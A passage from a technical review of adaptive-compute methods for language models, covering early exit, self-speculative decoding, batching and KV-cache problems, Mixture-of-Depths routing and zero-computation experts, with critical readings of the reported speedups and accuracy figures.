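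Later work changed the statistical method but largely kept the assumptions. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec and colleagues, 2024) adds a margin for sampling error to the measured performance gap and accepts a threshold only if the sum stays within the tolerance. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026), *Fast yet Safe* still assumes independent draws from one distribution and leaves changes in the distribution to future work. Pagadala also found that, on a looped model, changing the rule for picking the threshold could change which of two exit signals saved more compute.

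### What CALM saved, and what an oracle would save

With the softmax margin, CALM used these average numbers of decoder layers out of eight, with the estimated speedup of the whole model in brackets:

| Tolerance | News summaries | English to French | Questions on a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text differs by up to 0.1 | 5.73 (1.41×) | 3.35 (2.01×) | 1.65 (1.63×) |
| Text differs by up to 0.25 | 2.62 (2.57×) | 1.76 (2.83×) | 1.03 (1.88×) |
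| Quality drops by up to 0.02 | 3.75 (1.96×) | 3.19 (2.10×) | 1.65 (1.63×) |
| Quality drops by up to 0.05 | 1.73 (3.53×) | 1.96 (2.73×) | 1.65 (1.63×) |

Early exit used fewer layers but often more arithmetic, because computing the softmax margin requires multiplying the residual stream by the output matrix after every layer. At the strictest setting for summaries, the decoder performed over twice as many operations per token as it did without early exit. It was still faster because the next layer can start while the system computes the margin.

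The exit classifier used 7.16 layers at that setting but gave about the same speedup, 1.42. State similarity saved nothing there, and it often did worse than a baseline that stops every token at the same layer.

Schuster and colleagues also tested an oracle, an idealised rule that is given the full model's top token and stops at the first layer that predicts it. It needed only 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 layers on the three tasks, with almost no loss of quality. This oracle can stop earlier than one that waits for the settling layer. In the made-up table, it would stop at layer 3, before "London" briefly becomes the top token. Even so, the gap between 1.5 layers and 5.73 shows how much the number of layers used depends on detecting a settled prediction.

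An eight-layer model trained to predict from every layer is also an easy case for early exit. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) decoded every layer of the first Llama 7B, which had no such training, as it completed one Python function. A token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so a perfect exit rule that required no computation itself would have saved about a quarter of the computation. The "for" that opens a loop needed all 32 layers. The token "range" became the top prediction at layer 7, lost that position between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it.

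### Decoding the middle layers of newer models

Newer models seem to be harder to decode from the middle layer. Elhoushi and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, on Wikipedia text. Perplexity at the middle layer was 1,900 for Llama 2 7B and 110,000 for Llama 3 8B, while at the last layer it was below 6 for both. They attribute the increase at the middle layer to longer training.

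*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the same effect within one model. In early training checkpoints of Pythia-12B, similarity to the final layer rose steadily with depth. In late checkpoints, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose near the last layer. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning pushed the rise to even later layers.

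They also tested an oracle on several generations of models. It runs every layer, then takes the token from the first layer whose scores for the whole vocabulary are similar enough to the final ones. For each model they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while costing at most about five points of accuracy:

| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU exam questions | Layers skipped, GSM8K mathematics |
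|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit is losing its value as models improve, but their results don't all fit this trend. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models in the list, skipped the most, even though it is a mixture-of-experts model, a type they describe as less suited to early exit than dense models. Qwen3 8B scores 0.51 for overall suitability, almost the same as the older Llama 2 7B at 0.52. Each dataset had only 100 prompts, so small differences in accuracy amount to a few questions.

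The oracle's result isn't an upper bound, although the paper calls it one. A token can have the right top choice long before the scores of 100,000 other tokens resemble the final ones, and this oracle would still send it through more layers. The paper also uses the logit lens to read the middle layers, so a low score may only mean that the lens can't decode them.

In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) measured how much this matters at layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. He counts a token as acceptable if it belongs to the smallest set of top tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. Decoding layer 12 directly gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time. Rotating the stream first, with the best rotation he could fit, raised this to 5–10%, and adding one overall scale factor raised it to 35–47%. A full trained matrix with an offset, as in the tuned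 lens, reached 61–78%. Most of the information that looked missing was therefore present at layer 12, in a form the output matrix isn't trained to decode.

Adding a small neural network to the matrix raised the rate only from 63.8% to 64.5%. Kaplan concludes that the information available at that depth limits the rate. But the network scored 95.4% on its training examples, a sign of overfitting, so more data might help.

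Even a good readout doesn't work for every token. When Kaplan let all tokens exit at layer 12, perplexity under the full model rose from 1.70 to 178, and the text typically stayed coherent for about eight tokens. If each token has a 70% chance of being acceptable, the chance that eight in a row are is only 6%. Retraining the readout on the system's own faulty text cut the perplexity to 16 but kept the text coherent for only nine tokens. Running the full model on a fixed schedule, with half the usual compute, gave a perplexity of 14.4. Using a confidence test to decide when to run it gave 3.2 with the same compute. So the choice of which tokens exit matters a great deal, and it depends on the second premise.

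### Finding a signal that is both cheap and reliable

The probability of the top token helps predict whether the readout's token is acceptable. In Kaplan's tests on prose, the token was acceptable 6% of the time in the least confident tenth of cases and 92% of the time in the most confident tenth. The softmax margin and the entropy worked about equally well.

All three require multiplying by the output matrix, which takes as much compute as running 9.2 layers in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 5.0 in a 1.5-billion one and 2.4 in a 7-billion one. Testing after every layer, as CALM does, would therefore take more compute than running the layers. Kaplan tests at a single layer instead, so a token that settles at layer 5 still runs to layer 14, and one that settles at layer 15 runs to the end.

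The alternatives that take less compute were poor at identifying acceptable tokens. The similarity between neighbouring layers did no better than chance. A linear classifier applied directly to the residual stream did somewhat better. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable token, it ranked the acceptable one higher in 59–75% of cases, compared with 78–85% for the readout's confidence.

ADEPT nevertheless uses a similarity signal, because Yoo and colleagues also found decoding too expensive: in GPT-2 XL, 161 million operations per test against 119 million for a layer. ADEPT adds up the directions that the stream has had so far and compares the current direction with the sum:

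u_i = h_1/‖h_1‖ + … + h_(i−1)/‖h_(i−1)‖

exit at layer i if cos(h_i, u_i) ≥ δ

If the stream pointed along (1, 0) and then (0.8, 0.6), the sum of these directions is (1.8, 0.6). A current direction of (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.82 with that sum, so a threshold of 0.8 would stop the token and one of 0.9 would not. After an exit, a trained module predicts what the last layer's stream would have been, and the system decodes this prediction.

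The rule measures whether the residual stream has stopped changing direction, which is at best an indirect sign that the top token has settled. Kaplan tested only the similarity of neighbouring layers, so his negative result doesn't rule out using a longer history, as ADEPT does. On WikiText-103, ADEPT lowered the first Llama 7B's perplexity from 8.6 to 8.4 while using 20% less computation. Some of this improvement probably comes from extra training. Yoo and colleagues trained the 604-million-parameter module to predict real next tokens, whereas the full model had no tuning for these datasets. On classification, their fourfold speedup lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on the sentiment task and 11.3 on MNLI.

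Training the stopping decision together with the rest of the network may work better than adding a threshold afterwards. For the same calculated reduction in compute, Mohammed found that confidence-based exit raised the loss by 1.1%, while his learned gate raised it by 0.4%. However, his early-exit model gave all layers equal weight in training, which may have weakened its last layer.

### Acceptable tokens and wrong answers

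Kaplan also measured how much the right threshold depends on what users ask. With a readout at layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, he looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of early-exit tokens were acceptable. It was 0.30 for arithmetic word problems, 0.70 for customer service, 0.89 for English explanations and 0.98 for explanations of the same topics in Chinese.

To be safe for all seven kinds of text he tested, a system would need a threshold of 0.98, which would let half of the arithmetic tokens exit early instead of 96%. A threshold calibrated on arithmetic would be far too low for Chinese, and the statistical guarantees don't cover that kind of change in the text.

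Arithmetic looked like the safest kind of text for early exit. But its answers can be checked, and Kaplan gave three models 60 new problems each:

| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 correct | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 correct | 34 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 correct | 40 | 28 |

Both thresholds are stricter than the 0.30 that the calibration on acceptable tokens allowed for the smallest model. At 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B had an average acceptance of 87%, the highest of the seven kinds of text. But a typical answer has about 200 tokens, and perhaps five of them contain the result, so errors in those five barely change the average. The measure is also most lenient on those tokens, because many digits can be plausible just before the model writes one.

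The failure comes from the measure, not from calibration itself. CALM's procedure can calibrate on whole answers, and it would reject these thresholds if it measured the share of wrong results. Kaplan's other six kinds of text had no checkable answers, so their exit rates don't show that exiting early preserved quality.

With 60% of its tokens exiting early, the 7-billion-parameter model ran 1.35 times as fast on a laptop, but at about that exit rate it solved 34 of the 60 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, run in full, needs roughly a fifth of the computation and solved all 60. The problems were easy enough for every full model, so this doesn't show how the two would compare on harder ones. For this workload, though, the smaller model was the better choice for a user who wanted speed.

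### LayerSkip: training for early exit

Instead of looking for tokens that happen to settle early, one can train a model to settle earlier. LayerSkip does this in two ways. During training it randomly drops layers, and drops later layers more often. The probability of dropping layer l, counting from 0, is

p_l = p_max × (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

With 32 layers and p_max = 0.1, the first layer always runs, the middle ones are skipped about 4% of the time and the last one 10%. LayerSkip also adds a prediction loss at intermediate layers, using the same output matrix for every layer and giving later layers more weight. Applying this loss to all layers at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues rotate which layers receive it at each step.

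Further training Llama 2 7B with this recipe cut the middle layer's perplexity on Wikipedia from 1,900 to 8.1, close to the last layer's 4.3. Its answers improved much less. On open questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the middle layer went from 0.6% to 11.8% correct, while the last layer of the original model scored 58.5%. The recipe can also weaken the full model. Llama 3 8B dropped from 66.5% to 60.5% on MMLU.

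### Drafting with the early layers

Because half a model answers so poorly, LayerSkip doesn't rely on its early exits. It uses them as drafts, in a version of speculative decoding. Normally, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all in a single pass. In LayerSkip's self-speculative decoding, the first E layers of the model write the draft, and the remaining layers check it:

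1. The first E layers write d draft tokens, one after another.
2. The remaining layers process all the drafted positions in parallel, starting from the streams that the first E layers produced.
3. The system keeps the drafts up to the first one that differs from the full model's choice, and puts the full model's token in its place. It discards the rest.

Suppose the first layers draft "mat and fell asleep" after "The cat sat on the", and the full model would write "mat and went". The system keeps "mat and", replaces "fell" with "went", and drops "asleep", which the draft had based on the wrong word. Every word it keeps is the one the full model would have chosen after the same text. As long as the model always takes its top token, as in LayerSkip's experiments, the output is therefore the same as without drafting, and exiting too early wastes time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

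For an invented example, take a 32-layer model that drafts d = 4 tokens with its first 8 layers, and assume that each draft has an independent chance a = 0.8 of being right. If all four are right, the check also supplies a fifth token. The average number of tokens per round is

1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ = (1 − a⁵) / (1 − a) = 3.36

The system runs the first 8 layers five times, once for the last accepted token and once for each draft, and the other 24 layers once for all five positions together. That makes 64 layer runs in sequence, or 19 per token instead of 32, which is 1.68 times as fast if each run takes equally long. The arithmetic goes up, however. Five positions pass through 32 layers to yield 3.36 tokens, or 47.6 layer operations per token, about half as many again as usual. The gain comes from fetching the weights less often and from having fewer steps in sequence. If only half the drafts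 were right, a round would yield 1.94 tokens and take slightly longer than ordinary decoding. (These figures leave out the output matrix, which every draft also needs.)

Elhoushi and colleagues measured speedups of 1.34× to 2.16× on H100 GPUs, depending on the model and task. LayerSkip reached 1.81× on news summaries, where Draft & Verify, an earlier method that drafts by skipping middle layers, had reached 1.5× with the same model. On a second summarisation task, LayerSkip was slower than Draft & Verify, at 1.34× against 1.48×. The baseline in these comparisons is the model without LayerSkip's training. The check preserves the retrained model's output, so it doesn't recover any accuracy lost in retraining.

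A separate draft model avoids that loss. Kaplan cites speedups of about 2x on single-user hardware when the drafts come from a smaller model in the same family or a compressed copy of the main model. LayerSkip has the advantage of needing no second set of weights in memory and using a single KV cache for drafting and checking.

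## Missing cache entries and batches: when skipped layers save time

LayerSkip runs every layer for each token it keeps, so its KV cache has no gaps. If a system instead accepts early exits without running the remaining layers, a token that stops at layer 12 of 32 has no cache entries at layers 13 to 32, and later tokens that run deeper need them. In a batch, each pass also lasts until the deepest token has finished. Whether skipping layers saves any time depends on how the system handles these two problems.

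### Filling the gaps in the cache

CALM copies the token's residual stream from the exit layer to each skipped layer, as if the skipped layers had added nothing, and each one computes its keys and values from the copy. In OLMo 2 7B, the key and value matrices hold about a sixth of a layer's weights, so computing keys and values for 20 skipped layers takes as much arithmetic as running 3.3 layers in full. Stopping at layer 12 then saves about 52% of the layer computation, instead of the 62.5% it would save without this step.

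The copied entries are approximate because they lack what the skipped layers would have added to the stream. ADEPT instead computes the entries from its prediction of the last layer's stream. Yoo and colleagues point out that the skipped layers can then compute their entries in parallel, since none depends on another's output. But layer 13 then receives a prediction of layer 32's output, while in training it received only layer 12's.

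FREE (2023) keeps the stream of each token that exits early and runs its missing layers only when a later token in the same text has to go deeper. Suppose three tokens in a row stop at layer 12 and the fourth needs all 32. Layers 13 to 32 then run once, on all four positions together. This takes as much arithmetic as running without early exit, but only 3 × 12 + 32 = 68 layer runs have to happen one after another, instead of 128. The cache entries computed late are the ones the full model would have computed for that text, although a wrong token that exited early stays in the text. According to *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), EE-LLM also recomputes the skipped layers alongside the text's next token.

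SkipDecode (2023) prevents gaps in the cache by never giving a token more layers than the one before it, so no token uses a layer that an earlier one skipped. According to *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024), it also sets one exit point for all the tokens in a batch. Depth then depends on a token's position, not its content, so this is not variable compute in the sense used here. The last tokens of a text get the fewest layers, even if they contain the result of a calculation. *AdaSkip* (2025) similarly objects that this kind of skipping works with batches but may leave out important layers.

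Another option is to train the model to tolerate the gaps. *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) does this for looped versions of Mamba, a state-space model. Instead of a KV cache, each Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size state and updates it with every token. The looped models apply the same layers four times and keep a separate state for each iteration, so a token that stops after the first iteration is missing from the other three states. In a 370-million-parameter model trained only on complete states, such gaps raised perplexity from 12.2 to nearly 600 at worst.

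Yu and colleagues then continued training with some batches in which the later iterations ran only on tokens that hadn't stopped. This kept the larger model's perplexity within about 4% of its value with full computation. At two iterations per token, its perplexity was 12.30, compared with 12.72 for a model of the same size that runs its layers once. The 140-million-parameter version did worse than the single-pass model of its size, with a perplexity of 16.45 against 15.80. Benchmark scores hardly changed, but this is weak evidence because all the models scored close to chance on several benchmarks. The method also doesn't cover attention layers, whose KV caches would have gaps of their own.

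### The deepest token sets the pace

Suppose that each token independently has a 90% chance of stopping at layer 12 of 32. The average token needs 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 32 = 14 layers, but a pass can end at layer 12 only if every token in the batch stops there. With N tokens, the chance that at least one needs full depth is

1 − 0.9^N

This is 10% for one token, 57% for eight and 97% for 32. A batch of 32 therefore runs 31.3 layers on average and loses almost all of the saving.

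A system can try to settle the disagreement by making one decision for the whole batch. Liu and colleagues tested three such rules on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with LayerSkip training, using batches of 64 and a confidence threshold that about half the tokens pass at layer 15 of 40:

| Rule | Tokens that exit (GSM8K) | GSM8K mathematics correct | BIG-Bench Hard reasoning correct |
|---|---|---|---|
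| No early exit | none | 26.4% | 46.8% |
| Each text runs alone | 50.7% | 21.6% | 43.0% |
| Exit if all tokens pass | 0.5% | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Exit if more than half pass | 83.5% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Exit if any token passes | 100% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Requiring a unanimous vote protects answer quality but prevents nearly all early exits. A majority vote forced 17% of the tokens on the mathematics problems to exit without passing the confidence test, and all later tokens were then generated from context containing the resulting errors.

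The system in *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (Miao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) runs a batch through the layers until every token passes the threshold, then fills the cache entries for the skipped layers. It was at most 1.25 times as fast as running all the layers.

### Fewer operations in the same time

A system can let each token exit on its own instead of making one decision for the whole batch. But as long as one token continues, the processor still has to read the later layers' weights.

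Liu and colleagues show how much reading weights can dominate the time of a decoding pass. On an NVIDIA GB200 GPU, one pass of Llama 2 70B took 25.4 milliseconds for 16 requests and 28.1 milliseconds for 47. Nearly three times as many tokens took only about 10% longer, so removing tokens from a pass saves little time. The researchers also simulated early exits by setting how often tokens stop. Letting each token skip layers separately increased this model's throughput by at most 7.0%, even when 90% of tokens stopped a quarter of the way through the layers.

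Overheads can turn such a small gain into a loss. FlexiDepth adds small routers to Llama 3 8B that let each token bypass some of the upper 16 layers, and it skips 8 of the 32 layers on average. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) reports that FlexiDepth still generated text 21.0% more slowly than the original model for a single request and 14.6% more slowly for a batch of eight.

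vSkipper is their serving system for models of this kind. Each skipped layer still computes the token's keys and values, so the cache stays complete. When reading weights limits the speed, a skip only saves reading the cached entries of earlier tokens at that layer. Da and colleagues calculate when this is worthwhile. On an A100 GPU, deciding and sorting adds 2.67 milliseconds to each pass, enough time to read about 5.2 gigabytes. If tokens skip half of the 16 layers, and each cached token takes 4 KB per layer, the reading saved per cached token is

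0.5 × 16 × 4 KB = 32 KB

Skipping therefore saves time only when the texts in the batch contain more than about 158,000 tokens in total, such as 158 texts of 1,000 tokens each. When the total is below a threshold of this size, vSkipper runs every layer during generation.

Close to the server's maximum load, vSkipper reduced the average time per request by 36.8% on GSM8K and 13.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with the original model generating answers of the same length. Much of the 36.8% reduction probably came from less queueing, because a slightly faster server clears its queue much sooner when it is near maximum load. The wait for the first token fell by 66%. At a lower load, the time per request fell by only 6.6% and 4.6%. When requests arrived faster than the server could handle them, throughput rose by 11.3% and 7.4%, which is a better measure of the added capacity.

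### Releasing tokens early and finishing them later

*Apparate* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses early exit only to shorten waiting times, not to save computation. The system releases a token as soon as it passes the confidence test, then runs its remaining layers alongside the next token that fails the test, as FREE does. On Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, this cut the median time per token by 22.6–37.4%. On T5 it cut the median by over 70%, but the 95th percentile rose by 2.6–8.4%, mainly because tokens that don't exit early run in the same pass as the remaining layers of earlier tokens.

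Because Apparate eventually runs every layer, it can compare the tokens it released with those the full model would have chosen, and change the threshold when too many differ. It also moves the exit point when another layer would save more time. A threshold calibrated in advance can't adapt, which was the difficulty when Kaplan's texts changed from arithmetic to Chinese. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, FREE kept a fixed exit and its accuracy fell by up to 5.5%, while Apparate aimed to keep the loss below 1%. However, Apparate doesn't withdraw a wrong token, and later tokens may already depend on that token by the time Apparate finds the mistake.

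### Making deep tokens wait

DREX, a system built by Liu and colleagues, regroups tokens by depth. It pauses every text whose token needs the later layers, while the other texts continue with the early layers. After a few rounds, a single pass through the later layers processes all the waiting tokens, so the processor reads their weights once instead of once per round.

Take 100 texts, with a 90% chance that each token exits at a quarter of the depth. In the first round all 100 texts process a token and 10 of them have to wait. The next three rounds process about 90, 81 and 73 tokens. If the fourth round also runs the later layers for everyone waiting, the system has produced 344 tokens in the time of three quarter-depth passes and one full pass, or 1.75 full passes. Ordinary decoding would have produced 175 tokens, so DREX is 1.97 times as fast. In general, with exit probability p, exit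 depth r as a fraction of the whole, and one deep pass every k rounds,

speedup = (1 − p^k) / (1 − p) × 1 / (1 + (k − 1) r)

This assumes that reading weights takes all the time. For p = 0.9 and r = 0.25 the best choice is k = 7, which gives 2.09.

DREX can exceed this limit by letting a waiting text continue from the early layers' prediction, which the next deep pass checks, as in speculative decoding. If 40% of these predictions are right, the share of tokens that don't delay their text rises from 90% to 94%. Liu and colleagues measured speedups of 2.22–2.24× on Llama 2 70B with simulated exits of this kind, but the longest pauses within a text grew to as much as 2.64 times their usual length. Limiting the pauses reduced the speedup to about 1.5×.

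The simulated exits are more favourable than those of current models. With LayerSkip's actual exits on news summaries, DREX was 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast as the same models without early exit, and the summaries' overlap with reference texts fell by at most 1.4 points. On GSM8K, early exit lowered accuracy by up to 33 points, before any effect of batching. Regrouping only preserves the quality that the exit rule achieves for a single text.

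### When early exit saves time

A single user's device is the simplest case. No other token needs the skipped layers, so the processor doesn't have to read most of their weights. If reading weights takes all the time, the speedup is

1 / (1 − p (1 − r))

or 3.1× for 90% of tokens stopping at a quarter of the depth. Liu and colleagues calculated this figure rather than measuring it, and it leaves out the exit test and the missing cache entries. Kaplan's laptop reached 1.35× when 60% of tokens exited halfway. FlexiDepth's slowdown with a single request shows that a batch of one isn't sufficient. One decision that skips a long stretch of layers can spread its overhead over all of them, whereas FlexiDepth makes a new decision at each of 16 layers.

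On a shared server, skipping layers for individual tokens saves time when arithmetic or reading the cache takes longer than reading the weights, as happens with very large batches or long texts. In the simulated case with 90% exits, Llama 2 13B spent much of its time reading cached keys and values, and skipping those reads for each exited token made it 1.72 times as fast. DREX, which also delayed tokens that needed the deeper layers, made it 2.38 times as fast. With 527 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic limited the speed. DREX made that model 1.97 times as fast, but this was hardly faster than skipping token by token.

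When reading weights limits speed, tokens have to wait for each other, which saves time only if the share of tokens that exit (p) is larger than the fraction of the depth they run (r). With a deep pass every second round, the formula for DREX reduces to (1 + p) / (1 + r), which is above 1 only if p > r. So more than half of the tokens must be able to use an exit at half depth. The service also has to accept uneven output, and enough requests have to arrive to fill the deep pass.

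Even then, speculative decoding may be faster. Liu and colleagues found that when models summarized news, EAGLE, which drafts tokens with a small added module, gave larger speedups than DREX at 16 requests. Once requests filled the GPU's memory, DREX was ahead by 9–63%, depending on the model. When the models continued passages from books, fewer tokens exited early, and EAGLE stayed ahead on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

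## Routing tokens past layers and experts under a fixed budget

With an exit threshold, a token stops once the model is confident enough. The compute a text requires depends on how many tokens reach that threshold and at which layer, so it is unknown until the model has generated the text. A router can instead work within a fixed budget. The designer sets how many tokens a layer may process, and the model learns which ones to select.

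### How Mixture-of-Depths works

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, trained models at Google DeepMind in which some layers accept only k tokens of each text. At such a layer:

1. A router multiplies each token's residual stream x_i by a learned vector w, which gives the score r_i = w · x_i.
2. The layer picks the k tokens with the highest scores.
3. The picked tokens go through attention and the feed-forward step, attending only to each other. The layer multiplies the result f_i by the score and adds it to the stream: x_i′ = x_i + r_i f_i.
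4. All other tokens keep their stream unchanged: x_i′ = x_i.

The third step scales the layer's output by the score so that training can improve the router. Selection alone provides no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually doesn't move a token into or out of the top k. With the scaling, training can raise the scores of tokens whose predictions the layer improves.

Each layer processes the same number of tokens, k, whatever the text contains, so the hardware always multiplies matrices of the same size. Unlike in early exit, a token that skips one layer can still run the next, where it can attend to what the skipped layer computed for other tokens.

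The version that worked best alternated ordinary layers with routed layers that accepted 12.5% of the tokens, or 256 in a 2,048-token text. In a 32-layer model, the average token then goes through 16 + 16 × 0.125 = 18 layers, or 56.25% of them. Attention in a routed layer takes 1/64 of the usual computation, because it compares 256 queries with 256 keys instead of 2,048 with 2,048. Routing every layer worked much worse, as did accepting less than 12.5% of the tokens.

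A token that bypasses a layer stores no keys and values there, so the KV cache also shrinks to 56.25% of its full size. Later tokens can't attend to the missing entries, but these gaps do less harm than those left by early exit because the model is trained with them from the start. Raposo and colleagues point out that a routing decision affects later predictions as well as the current one, and that training has to balance the two.

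During training, compute varies from token to token, but two texts of equal length use the same total amount, even if one is a nursery rhyme and the other a proof.

### Selecting tokens during generation

The ranking causes a problem when the model generates text, because the system has to decide whether a token goes through the layer before later tokens exist. Suppose k = 2 and the first six tokens score 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. After four tokens, the fourth ranks second and would go through the layer, but the sixth later pushes it out. In training, the whole text is available, so the layer can rank all the tokens at once.

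Raposo and colleagues had the model predict from a token's own residual stream whether the token would be in the top k. One version adds a training loss that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the rest, which worsens the main training objective by about 0.2–0.3%. Another trains a small separate network to make the prediction and leaves the main objective unaffected. The predictions were right 97–99% of the time, though always predicting "not selected" would be right 87.5% of the time. Replacing the top-k ranking with these predictions hardly changed the results on 500 million tokens of new text.

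During generation, however, the budget is no longer exact, because the predictor decides about each token separately. More or less than 12.5% of a text's tokens may go through a routed layer. Batching also reduces the saving, as it does for early exit.

### Results at equal training compute

Raposo and colleagues compared routed and standard models of up to 3 billion parameters at three training budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. At each budget, the best routed model used about as many operations per forward pass as the best standard one, but it had more parameters because routing reduced the operations needed per parameter. It did up to 1.5% better on the training objective.

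Designers can also use the saving for speed. A routed model with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best standard model of the same size, and its training steps ran more than 60% faster. Both models had the same training compute, so the routed model, which used less compute per step, trained for more steps and saw more text. This is useful when compute is scarcer than data, but it doesn't show that the routed model would match the standard one if both trained on the same text.

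As a control, Raposo and colleagues replaced the learned scores with random numbers. These models did drastically worse than both the standard models and those with learned routing, so it matters which tokens the layer picks.

The comparisons measured only how well the models predicted text. In a summary also titled *Mixture-of-Depths*, Graphcore Research points out that the method's practical usefulness is hard to judge without tests on a variety of tasks. Such tests matter because pruned and early-exit models have often stayed fluent while losing the ability to calculate.

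### Adding routers to trained models

Later methods add routers to already trained models. FlexiDepth freezes the original weights and trains a router and a small correction module for each of the upper layers. The router either runs the layer or skips it, but the backward pass treats this decision as if it were continuous so that gradients can reach the router.

FlexiDepth encourages skipping by penalizing executed layers, but the designer can't tell from the size of the penalty how many layers the model will skip. Da and colleagues trained such routers for two Qwen3 models and varied the penalty while monitoring how much the models skipped. Training took about 40 GPU-hours for the 4-billion-parameter model and 60 for each run of the 8-billion-parameter model.

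SkipGPT comes closer to a fixed budget. It has a separate router before each attention step and each feed-forward step, so a token can skip one and run the other. As Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, describe it, training penalises the difference between a target and the average share of steps that tokens execute. Their own method, AVERT, accepts a different target for each user request. The router receives the target along with the token's stream, and the penalty for a request is

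| average share of layers executed − target |

Two tokens that run 12 and 20 of 32 layers average 16 layers, which meets a 50% target exactly. In tests with three Llama models, the average deviation from the target was at most 1.15 percentage points.

Some routers choose layers for a whole input instead of for each token. *LayerRoute* (2026) uses a frozen model with half a billion parameters, averages the residual streams of all tokens, and makes one decision per layer. *FiRST* (2024) found that the best layers to skip depend on the task. When Llama 3 8B skipped 15% of its layers, its routers always skipped layers 7 to 9 and 21 for English-to-German translation. For questions about a given passage, the only layer they always skipped was 22.

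How much skipping harms a model depends on the test. *Dr.LLM* (2025) collects scores for methods that save four of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B:

| Method | GSM8K mathematics | MMLU exam questions | HumanEval programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerSkip | 0.4 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| ShortGPT | 53.6 | 66.4 | 9.2 |
| FlexiDepth | 65.7 | 66.3 | 32.3 |

The three methods perform about equally well on the exam questions. However, FlexiDepth, which chooses layers for each token, preserves far more mathematics and programming ability than ShortGPT, which removes the same layers for every token. FlexiDepth still lost 6.1 points on mathematics.

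Dr.LLM's router scored 74.9 on the same mathematics test after training on 4,000 examples generated by a search procedure, compared with 326,000 examples for FlexiDepth. FlexiDepth scored 6.1 points below its full model, which puts the full model at 71.8, also below Dr.LLM's router. Either Dr.LLM's routing improves on the full model or the two methods were tested under different conditions, so the gap may not be due to routing alone.

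### Soft gates and counted savings

Token-Selective Attention, the method that Mohammed tested on small character-level models, doesn't skip layers during training at all. After each layer, a small network computes a number p between 0 and 1 for every token, and the next layer's output F enters the stream at reduced strength:

x′ = x + (1 − p) F

Mohammed counts 1 − p as the share of the layer the token uses. By this count, a model trained on Shakespeare's text saved 20.4% of its layer operations with no penalty for using them. He calls this his central finding and concludes that the gates learn to skip from the prediction loss alone.

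The starting values of the gates suggest a simpler explanation. Mohammed set them so that p is about 0.27 before any training. The model has six layers, of which the first always runs, so the untrained gates already count as a saving of

1 − (1 + 5 × 0.73) / 6 = 22%

The trained model's 20.4% is slightly less than this, and the 22.8% he reports with a small penalty is almost the same. The count on a sorting task was 22.5%. These averages are no evidence that the gates learned to save compute, though the gates may still have learned to treat tokens differently. A layer can also make up for a gate of 0.73 by writing a vector 1.37 times as long.

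The counted saving rose to 54.9% on a task that only required copying a sequence and fell to 13.9% on Wikipedia text. With a larger penalty, the Shakespeare model's counted saving reached 50.4%, while its loss rose by less than 0.5%. When the penalty was increased another tenfold, the gates closed almost completely and the loss rose by 5.9%.

Soft gates save no computation until a hard rule replaces them, and even then Mohammed's model ran at most 2.3% faster. When Li and colleagues applied a threshold to FeatureGate's soft gates after training, the model skipped a meaningful number of layers only when its perplexity got much worse. If a model will skip layers at inference, it is safer to have it skip them during training too, as FlexiDepth and AVERT do.

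### Experts that do no work

A router can also vary how much computation each token gets within a layer, as in LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan. Each of its 28 layers has 512 ordinary feed-forward experts and 256 zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged. The router picks 12 experts from the combined set for each token. If five of them are zero-computation experts, only seven feed-forward experts process the token.

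According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, a token uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, and about 27 billion on average. Based on the published dimensions, using one more ordinary expert in every layer adds 1.06 billion parameters, so the range runs from tokens that use no ordinary experts to tokens that use 12 in every layer. These are the limits of the architecture, and typical tokens should vary less. A token that picked only zero-computation experts would still use 69% as many parameters as the average token.

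Without a constraint, the model would use too few zero-computation experts. Meituan's team set a target of eight ordinary experts per token and added an adjustable bias b_i to each ordinary expert's score when the router ranks them. After each training step, the bias changes in proportion to

8 / (12 × 512) − T_i / (12 × T)

where T_i is the number of tokens that picked expert i and T is the number of tokens in the batch. The two terms are equal when one token in 64 picks the expert. If more tokens pick it, its bias falls and it becomes harder to pick. The zero-computation experts need no adjustment of their own, because once the ordinary experts receive eight choices per token, the other four must go to them. After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average stayed within 1% of the target.

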